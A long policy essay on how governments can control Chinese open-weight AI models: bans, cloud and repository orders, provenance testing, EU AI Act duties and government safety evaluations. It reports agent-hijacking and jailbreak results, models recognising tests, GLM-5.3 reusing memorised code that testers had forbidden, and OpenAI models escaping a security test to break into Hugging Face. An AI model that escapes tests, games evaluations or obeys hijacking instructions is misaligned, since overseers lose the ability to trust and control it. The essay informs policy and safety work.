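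There are good reasons to doubt that a Chinese developer would accept American supervision in exchange for chips. Beijing might not allow it, and the developer could use Chinese chips instead. The bargain would also lose its force once the model's weights were public, since taking away the chips would not recall them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls work on open models only at certain chokepoints. The developer would also have to believe that Washington would keep its side, which trade politics makes doubtful. Trump suggested in November that Commerce might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to the Associated Press.

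### The case for and against a wider ban

Supporters of tougher measures compare Chinese models with Huawei's telecoms equipment. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says a congressional committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to provide about $5 billion to remove it. The report finds that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, often in ways that are hard to track, and that ordinary tests may miss differences in how the models behave.

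The comparison is weaker for a model than for a phone mast, because a company can often replace the model behind a customer-service agent by changing some software and repeating its tests, while a carrier has to send crews to each site. Replacement gets harder when a company has fine-tuned a Chinese model on its own data and built several products on it, or does not know that a supplier has done so. The report's finding on tracking therefore supports a disclosure rule more than a ban.

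Critics' first objection is cost. American companies use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and nearly as good as the best American ones, and even the House report acknowledges that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price buyers want. A ban would push those companies towards more expensive closed models and reduce the competition that keeps prices down. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* expected earlier proposals to restrict remote access to slow rivals' military and AI development but also to limit innovation in the United States. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who say a ban would expose weaknesses in American AI without stopping China's progress. The newspaper has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but a developer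 that gives its weights away would lose little revenue if Americans stopped downloading them.

The security benefit of a ban depends on which products it covers. Banning a Chinese developer's app and API would keep Americans' prompts off servers in China, and users could switch to other services fairly easily. Extending the ban to model weights run on American servers would protect no additional data and would account for most of the cost to business. The extension would improve security only if the weights contained hidden behaviour, which nobody has publicly shown in a Chinese developer's official weights. The House report first recommends building an American alternative and finding out which Chinese models are already in use.

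## Controlling open-weight models after release

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the American company Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer, as Khawam recounts. Six weeks later Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which no government can switch off because nobody knows where all the copies are.

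### What a developer gives up by publishing

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that current rules cope badly with open weights because developers cannot recall them and users can bypass the built-in safeguards. A developer that finds a flaw can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it. It also receives no prompts from people who run the weights themselves, so a data-protection order to stop collecting those prompts would have no effect.

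Anyone with a copy can also change how the model behaves. Fine-tuning on a small set of examples can remove most refusals. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites research from May 2026 that found this quick and easy. Andrew Yoon of the American non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. This anecdote shows that the model no longer refused, but not whether its instructions would have worked.

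The evidence on hacking is firmer. When programmers repair a security flaw in open-source software, the repair is often public before users receive the update. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn such repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks. The provider of a hosted model with this ability could watch for such requests and close the accounts behind them.

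### Local hosting as a remedy for data transfers

Running the weights locally keeps data out of the developer's hands, since the developer no longer controls the model. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the material contained real attack commands. It then ran Z.ai's GLM 5.2 on its own hardware and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. None of its sensitive data had to leave the company. Few firms have Hugging Face's expertise, but a cloud host can run the model for them.

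Weights are only numbers and cannot send data anywhere, but the software around them can. A firm that runs a Chinese model locally still has to check whether that software reports usage to its maker, and whether the model can use tools such as a web browser. An attacker could trick an agent with internet access into passing on confidential data, whichever country its weights came from.

A data-protection authority can accept local hosting as a nearly complete solution. A safety authority still has to test the host's version, because the answers stay the same unless the host changes the model. The federal DeepSeek order does not distinguish between hosting locations. Katie Moussouris, founder of the American company Luta Security, pointed out that American hosting would avoid most of the risks behind the order, according to KIberblick's *USA verbannen DeepSeek aus allen Bundesbehörden* (2026).

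### The remaining points of control

A government can still give orders to the companies that store, run, use or resell the weights.

| Who | Possible order | Main ways round it |
|---|---|---|
| Model repository | Remove the model or block downloads in the country | Foreign repositories, file-sharing networks, existing copies |
| Cloud host | Stop offering the model, or meet conditions for offering it | Foreign hosts, or renting empty machines and loading the weights |
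| Developer, through its licence | Change the terms, if the developer is within reach | Ignoring the terms |
| Deployer | Declare, replace or stop using the model | Not knowing what a supplier's product contains |
| Seller of a derived model | Name the original model, or stop selling to certain customers | Renaming the model, or training a new one on its answers |

The model repository Hugging Face is an American company, so a US order would bind it. In 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on abusive forum posts. In March 2023 someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA on BitTorrent, though Meta had given them only to approved researchers. Meta used copyright notices to get copies taken off Hugging Face and GitHub, but the leaked files kept circulating. A state that wanted to remove DeepSeek's weights could not rely on copyright, because their MIT licence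 allows anyone to share them.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a ban on models that fail safety tests would still be worthwhile. Users need a repository to get the weights or a cloud company to run them, and US law can reach both. The reporter Tony Peng objects that published weights spread worldwide in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy answers that gun laws save lives even though some criminals remain armed.

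Banning an open-weight model would restrict businesses more than hackers. A bank's lawyers won't let it run a banned model from a file-sharing site, so ordinary commercial use would fall sharply. A hacking group needs only one copy, which it could get from ModelScope, Alibaba's repository in China, or over BitTorrent, which the French company Mistral used to release its first model in 2023. Guns are also a poor comparison because each one has to be made, while copying weights costs almost nothing.

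**Cloud hosts.** Governments can control the largest models most easily through cloud hosts, because most firms would rent the hardware needed to run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Stored at four bits each, a common form of compression, they take up 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so loading the model takes ten chips. A model with 7 billion parameters needs 3.5 gigabytes at the same compression and runs on a laptop, so an order to hosts would barely affect its use.

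In 2025 the White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. Officials who feared holding back innovation stopped it, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The guarantee might have worked as a ban, since hosts cannot prove that a model's weights are free of hidden behaviour. The order would also have covered only hosts that sell access to a model. A host that rents out empty machines may not know what its customers run on them.

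**Licences.** Only the copyright holder can enforce a licence, and a Chinese developer has no reason to enforce one for Washington. Even a developer that wants to enforce its licence can do little once the weights are public. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on Meta's Llama, whose licence prohibited military use. Meta called the use unauthorised but had no way to take the weights back. The developer's home government has more control because it can act before publication. Uren cites reports that Beijing is considering export controls on new open-weight models.

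Organisations that deploy AI models may not know which ones they use, even if a government already supervises them, as it does contractors, banks and hospitals. KIberblick advises suppliers to list every model in their products, including those that a model router might call. The router sends each prompt to whichever of several models suits it best, so a product can include a Chinese model as a backup without the supplier's sales staff knowing.

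**Sellers of derived models.** Congress is considering two measures that would bring these sellers under federal purchasing rules. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October 2026, would stop agencies from buying software that relies on models from "foreign entities of concern". Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would bar the Pentagon from using ten Chinese companies' models and "derivative models". Zhou describes derivative models as those whose weights, parameters or training outputs derive substantially from a restricted model through fine-tuning, distillation, merging or quantisation (storing the numbers less precisely to save space).

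The Senate definition is better than the phrase "developed using" in the DeepSeek order, though neither proposal is law. It lists the methods that count, and the word "substantially" excludes a program that contains only a few lines of DeepSeek's code. The definition would be hardest to apply to distillation, because a developer can train on answers from several models at once and the finished weights do not record how much each one contributed.

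### American proposals to restrict the weights themselves

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, considered whether the government should restrict powerful open-weight models, monitor them and prepare to act, or promote them. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict published weights "at this time", but to collect and evaluate evidence of risks and keep the option of restricting some classes of model later. NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after models with the dangerous ability had already been released.

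The Biden administration followed this advice in the next American rule, issued in January 2025. The rule required licences to export the weights of some advanced closed models but excluded published weights, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and in its AI plan that July it encouraged American companies to publish open models.

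Senator Josh Hawley proposed the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. The bill would prohibit importing any AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, starting 180 days after it became law. It would also prohibit exporting AI technology to China. Violators would face the penalties in US export-control law, which go up to 20 years in prison.

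The bill covers any technology that "could be used to contribute" to AI, including chips and operating systems, but it leaves gaps. Its main list of definitions includes "export" but not "importation", so a court would have to decide whether a download is an import. A company that had the weights before the deadline would not need to import them again. An American model built on DeepSeek's weights might not count as developed in China. Gupta and Reddie (2025) argued in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill would hurt American AI more than it protected it. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) records no later step. It will lapse in January 2027 when the current Congress ends.

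The administration dropped several ideas in 2025, including the order on hosts. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office had considered a public warning about Chinese AI labs, and the Commerce Department had circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open-source models.

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the debate turned to intellectual property. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale, which Moonshot denied. Officials condemned covert, industrial-scale distillation, in effect distinguishing it from ordinary distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). That distinction would support measures against particular developers but not against Chinese weights in general.

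Just Security argues that companies with such complaints should go to the International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing goods out of the United States. But in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the commission's power covers physical articles, not files sent over the internet, so the commission probably could not stop downloads of model weights.

The industry mostly opposed restrictions. In a letter, 179 AI companies asked the administration to keep open models available, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. Anthropic did not sign, saying it opposed a blanket ban on open weights but wanted policies to stop distillation by companies in authoritarian states. All of these companies have money at stake, since open models are cheap inputs for some and competitors for others.

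In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the unpublished text explicitly states that it does not restrict open models after release. Policy so far therefore remains consistent with NTIA's advice against restrictions. The monitoring has gone less well. The House Homeland Security Committee found that the use of Chinese models is still hard to track.

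### How to tell that a product contains a given model

The simplest way to find out which model a product is built on is to ask the seller. Hugging Face's model pages have a field for the original model, and a customer can require the same information in a contract, but both depend on honest answers. A model's own answers about its identity are even less reliable. In December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT, probably because its training text included ChatGPT's answers.

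Technical traces are harder to fake. A tokenizer splits text into the pieces, called tokens, that a model reads. Developers who build on existing weights usually keep the tokenizer, because replacing it means retraining much of the model. Many APIs report how many tokens each prompt used, so a tester can look for a shared tokenizer by sending the same unusual strings to two services and comparing the counts.

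This kind of trace helped expose the best-documented Western product built on Chinese weights. In March 2026 the American company behind the programming tool Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without saying what it was based on. A developer noticed an identifier in its traffic that pointed to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and a Moonshot employee reported that the two models' tokenizers were identical. Cursor then confirmed that it had built on Kimi, TechCrunch reported. The company said only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the Kimi base, and a co-founder said not mentioning Kimi at launch was a mistake.

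Kimi's licence required products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Moonshot said that Cursor had used the model under an authorised arrangement with an American host, Fireworks AI. Outsiders discovered that Cursor's Composer 2 was built on Kimi only because of a careless label, which suggests that a regulator might learn little about such links without help. Composer 2 would almost certainly be a derivative model under the Senate's definition, despite all the training Cursor had added.

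Tokenizers and architecture can also mislead about a model's origin. In 2023 developers noticed that Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, had the same architecture as Meta's Llama with two components renamed. 01.AI had borrowed Llama's design but trained its own weights. DeepSeek made its smaller R1 models by further training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, so a model with DeepSeek's name can have Meta's tokenizer and mostly Meta's weights.

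A tester who has both models' weights can compare them directly. A file's digital fingerprint identifies only exact copies, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so researchers look for statistical patterns that survive further training. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between such patterns in Huawei's Pangu Pro and a Qwen model. Huawei denied having built Pangu on another company's model. Critics questioned whether the method could tell related models from unrelated ones, and no independent body settled the matter.

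For a product that is available only through an API, the tester has to work from its answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test for this:

1. The tester sends the same random, hard-to-predict pieces of text to the suspect, to the possible parent and to a set of unrelated control models.
2. For each text, the tester records the first token each model produces, and then calculates how often the suspect's token matches each of the others'.
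3. A statistical test checks whether the suspect matches the possible parent significantly more often than it matches every control. If it does, the tester concludes that the suspect derives from that parent.

Suppose the tester uses 1,000 texts and the suspect model matches the parent on 60 per cent of them. If the closest control matches on 45 per cent, the gap is far too large to be chance. If it matches on 57 per cent, chance could explain the gap, and the test finds no link.

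Nikolić and colleagues tried this test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. Between 90 and 95 per cent of the links it reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the real links. The largest models they tested had 4 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is 700 times that size. The test can miss models that a developer has modified heavily. It can also wrongly link independent models with similar training data, such as two medical models. The researchers did not try it on deliberately disguised models.

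The test is also harder to run on commercial products. It requires the model's raw next token, but a shop's customer-service assistant follows hidden instructions and may refuse to continue random text.

An enforcement agency would also see more false alarms than these figures suggest, because most products it checks would be compliant. If 50 of 1,000 products contained a DeepSeek derivative, a test that found 80 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the rest would flag 40 products correctly and 19 by mistake. About a third of the flags would be false, so a flag would justify further inquiry but not a penalty on its own.

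A model can sometimes be traced to the one it was derived from by an ability that only the original's private training data could explain. In 2024 a team that included Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that could read images. The Chinese developers of another model, MiniCPM, showed that Llama3-V could recognise ancient characters on bamboo strips and made the same mistakes as MiniCPM. They had scanned and labelled the strips for MiniCPM and never published the data. The students apologised and withdrew Llama3-V.

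A regulator with power over the seller can demand the training records and inspect the weights, so it can skip most outside testing. Outside tests are more useful for deciding which sellers to inspect.

### How widely companies use Chinese models

Nobody has a complete count of how widely open-weight models are used. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) reports that Chinese developers' models accounted for 17.1 per cent of recent downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 15.8 per cent for American developers' models. By January 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had reached about 700 million downloads there. Download counts are a rough guide to use, because automated systems may fetch the same file thousands of times, while a cloud host can serve millions of people from a single download.

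Usage data avoids that problem but covers fewer people. OpenRouter, an American service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz analysed 100 trillion tokens of the service's traffic. In the year to late 2025, Chinese open models handled about 13 per cent of weekly traffic on average, and almost 30 per cent in some weeks. OpenRouter's customers are developers who compare prices, so the share among all businesses is probably lower.

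Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, estimated that 20 to 30 per cent of start-ups use open models and that 80 per cent of those use Chinese ones, which makes 16 to 24 per cent of all start-ups. His estimate is often misquoted as 80 per cent of American start-ups.

These figures predate Kimi K3. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source models*, Feng (2026) reported in July that adoption outside China was still growing.

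### How far they lag behind closed models

Sebastian Raschka (2026), a machine-learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Raschka based both estimates on scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models.

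Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI's index shows an average lag of four months since January 2026. Uren reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months in July, depending on the ability measured. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles a public test, so private tests are probably a better guide to ability on new tasks.

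A ban on Chinese weights would therefore set American companies that need open weights back by about three months, the gap between Kimi and Ergo, and deprive them of some of the cheapest models. The short lag between closed and open models also limits what any control on weights can achieve. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability, a government may have less than a year before anyone can download a model that has it too.

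Chinese companies may not keep publishing their best models. In November 2025 Zixuan Li, a product director at Z.ai, said it was "necessary to be open right now" for people to use the company's models. The House report concludes that Chinese developers have begun to make money from the dependence their open models created. If they start to keep their newest models on their own servers, foreign customers will have to send prompts to China or do without those models. Orders to app stores, data-protection rules and payment sanctions would then work on those models, but not on the weights already published.

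## Safety duties and testing for foreign models

A government can ban a foreign model without help from its developer, but most safety duties need the developer's cooperation. Only the developer can test the model before release, document its training or correct a weakness in the next version. The EU's AI Act places such duties on developers anywhere in the world. Governments and security companies can test foreign models themselves, without permission when the weights are public.

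### The AI Act's duties on developers abroad

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, uploading a model's weights to a public repository counts as putting it on the market. The duties of the company, which the act calls the provider, depend on whether the model is open source and whether it poses systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

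| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the developer is outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
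| Safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. DeepSeek's MIT licence meets the licensing requirement. The guidelines exclude licences that require large users to get separate permission. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Developers that adopt such terms would probably have to provide the EU with full documentation and appoint a representative.

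An AI Act representative has more duties than the GDPR representative DeepSeek appointed in Vienna. It must keep the model's technical documentation for ten years and answer questions from the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why, so the regulator would find out even if the developer stayed silent.

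Exempt developers still have to summarise their training data. Under the Commission's template, they list the main public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text. Stanford CRFM found that DeepSeek's disclosure for its V3 model does not separate text the company crawled itself from text in existing public datasets, so it would fall short of the template. DeepSeek has until August 2027 to fix this for V3 and R1, because the act allows extra time for models released before August 2025. Newer models, such as DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3, had to comply from their release.

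### The 10^25 threshold

The act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). A common way to estimate this number is to multiply the model's active parameters by the number of tokens in its training text, then by six. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token, and in many recent models they are a small part of the total.

DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for V3. Multiplying the two figures together and then by six gives about 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, a third of the threshold. The same calculation gives about 3.0 × 10^24 for Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Both models therefore fell below the threshold for the safety duties, although they were among the best open models of their time.

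Kimi K3 is probably above the threshold of 10^25 operations or close to it. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1 trillion for K2. If it uses the same share of its parameters per token as K2, about 90 billion, its training would reach the threshold after roughly 19 trillion tokens, only a fifth more than K2 was trained on.

A developer that crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or its number of users. It may need this power more often as developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of computation. The figures above come from the developers, and a European inspector cannot visit a data centre in China to check them.

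### When a European company takes over the duties

Some of the act's duties can shift to a company that regulators can reach. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Perplexity's retraining of R1 to remove Chinese censorship almost certainly used far less, so DeepSeek remains the provider of that model.

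Cursor, by contrast, counts as a provider of Composer 2, although its duties cover only what it changed. The company said that only about a quarter of the computing power used to build the model went into the Kimi base. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much as the base, which is about nine times the guidelines' threshold.

Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there also becomes the model's provider. Regulators then have a local company to deal with, but that company has no records of the original training and can't create them.

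Companies that use a foreign model for sensitive decisions, such as hiring or lending, will have their own duties, including risk management and human oversight. These duties would apply to a European bank that ran Kimi on its own servers. But an amending law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The dates for the duties on general-purpose models have not changed.

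### Powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require access to it through an API or its source code. If it has serious concerns about systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers can also be punished for refusing to provide documents or access.

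The maximum fine for a small developer is €15 million, because 3 per cent of turnover exceeds that only when turnover is above €500 million. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The maximum fine would be about a sixth of its 2025 revenue. Collecting it from a company with no European assets would be as hard as collecting a GDPR fine.

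The power to withdraw a model has the same weakness, because the Commission addresses its request to the provider. DeepSeek's app may be easier to stop than its model. When the same company makes a model and the product built on it, the AI Office has the powers of a product-safety authority over the product. If the product poses a serious risk and nothing else works, the AI Office can order the removal of online content and, if that fails, require online services to restrict access. Those orders would bind intermediaries, unlike the Berlin commissioner's notices to Apple and Google. These powers are untested for chatbots, and the AI Office would first have to show that the product poses a serious risk.

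Euronews said in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) that the new powers made Brussels the world's top AI regulator. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff at the time (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). By October, critics in Europe were faulting the pace and resourcing of the Commission's enforcement (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026).

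The Commission's clearest public warning so far concerned American companies. On 11 September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. Regnier added that the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have European offices and could lose European customers.

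Developers can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice on transparency, copyright and safety. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer. Meta refused to sign. The more than 180 signatories that the Commission announced in July 2026 joined a different code, on the act's transparency requirements for chatbots and AI-generated content. It is harder to tell which Chinese developers have an AI Act representative, because the act does not require them to publish the appointment.

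Some Chinese developers take safety steps without a European order. In August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is a short time to examine such a model, and Z.ai alone decided when the period was over.

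### California and the federal bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not exempt foreign developers, but few Chinese developers are likely to meet either threshold yet. DeepSeek's V3 took about a thirtieth of the computing power needed to fall under the law, and Z.ai's revenue was about a fifth of the $500 million threshold.

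No federal law imposes comparable duties. In December 2026 the publication Transformer listed three major proposals in Congress, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

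Evaluators could work in San Francisco but would need Beijing's consent to work in Hangzhou. An approval rule would be easier to apply to a Chinese model. The US government could order American hosts and repositories not to offer unapproved models, though anyone could still download them from China.

### Testing without the developer's consent

CAISI can test Chinese models without asking their developers for access. It downloads the published weights, runs them on rented servers and gives the models the same tasks as American ones. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks.

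One group of tests measured how often an AI agent doing a job for its user, such as sorting email, followed an attacker's hidden instructions. This form of prompt injection is called agent hijacking. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. CAISI also measured how often models complied with openly malicious requests after a jailbreak, and how often they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Its later evaluations covered models from other developers.

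| Model | Report | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | September 2025 | Followed an attacker's instructions 12 times as often as American frontier models; complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests after a jailbreak, against 8 per cent |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the American frontier; safety not covered |
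| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | No public hijacking attack succeeded; never refused to develop exploits |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Safeguards did not stop offensive hacking |

The GLM-5.2 report gives the most detail on method. CAISI tested 31 published hijacking attacks for four possible attacker goals, such as stealing data, and hid the attacks in emails, calendar entries or documents. For each combination of goal and hiding place, it chose the attack that worked best on one set of cases and measured it on new ones. None of the chosen attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. An automated system that kept inventing new attacks eventually succeeded, sooner than against closed American models but later than against other open-weight ones.

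GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. CAISI sent it 30 clearly malicious hacking requests, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. This suggests that its safeguards respond more to the wording of a request than to the harm the work could cause.

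CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July 2026, four days before its weights were due for release. The test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so the result shows a danger to small, poorly protected companies more than to banks.

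The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 13 attack scenarios modelled on real incidents. The model completed three at least once and refused none (Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). In a separate test, it repeatedly reproduced code from memory to reach the right answer, although Irregular had forbidden this. A company that runs the model as an agent would want to know this before giving it access to anything important.

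Attackers already use Chinese open-weight models. The House committee cites public reports that an intruder who breached several large South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October 2026 used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Training the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably might not have prevented the breaches, since removing the safeguards from an open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars, by the committee's estimate.

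### Are the comparisons fair?

Critics can object that CAISI's comparison is uneven, because it tested GLM-5.2 as bare weights but tested the American models with their developers' filters. DeepSeek made a related point in a paper on R1 that *Nature* published in September 2025. It rated the bare model's safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and much better once DeepSeek's own filtering system was added.

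CAISI's choice suits a company deciding what to install, because a company that runs GLM-5.2 itself gets only the weights. But it is a poor way to judge how much care the developers took. For that, the best comparison is with American open-weight models, which also reach users without filters. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on several models. R1 complied with all of them, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 with 96 per cent and OpenAI's closed o1-preview with 26 per cent. CAISI included an American open-weight model, gpt-oss, in its DeepSeek study. A fuller comparison would test every open model both with the same filters and without any.

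Hijacking scores depend heavily on how hard the testers try. When CAISI tested the method on an American model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new attacks written by its experts raised the success rate from 11 to 81 per cent, it reported in January 2025. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each. Attacks that worked on the stronger models usually worked on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. The ranking of models is therefore more reliable than their individual scores, and GLM-5.2's perfect result against published attacks does not guarantee that it would resist new ones.

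A model may also detect that it is being tested. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional, and within a few months Chinese models have nearly caught up with American ones at detecting tests (Chow (2026), *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*). A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. This would also make it harder to find hidden behaviour of the kind that Anthropic's researchers trained into a model.

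Capability results depend on who picks the tasks. On benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about two months behind the American frontier, but CAISI (2026) found a gap of eight months on a set fixed in advance that included unpublished tasks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Small differences between scores mean little. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent on a test of building attacks in CAISI's own report and 24 per cent in the joint report two weeks later.

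### Political content and insecure code

CAISI tests models for political slant by asking about subjects such as the treatment of Uyghurs and counting how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points each answer agrees with. Choosing the talking points involves judgement, and the Kimi study's scores cannot be compared with those from September 2025 because it used a longer list of questions. CAISI found that K2 Thinking was less censored in English than in Chinese and barely censored in Spanish or Arabic, so a European business using it in Spanish would see little of this slant.

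A Chinese model's slant does not always pass to models derived from it. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that researchers asked a DeepSeek model and a model distilled from it about Uyghur detention camps. The DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of them, while the distilled model answered that evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". A regulator that wants to act on a derived model has to test it directly, because results for the original may not apply.

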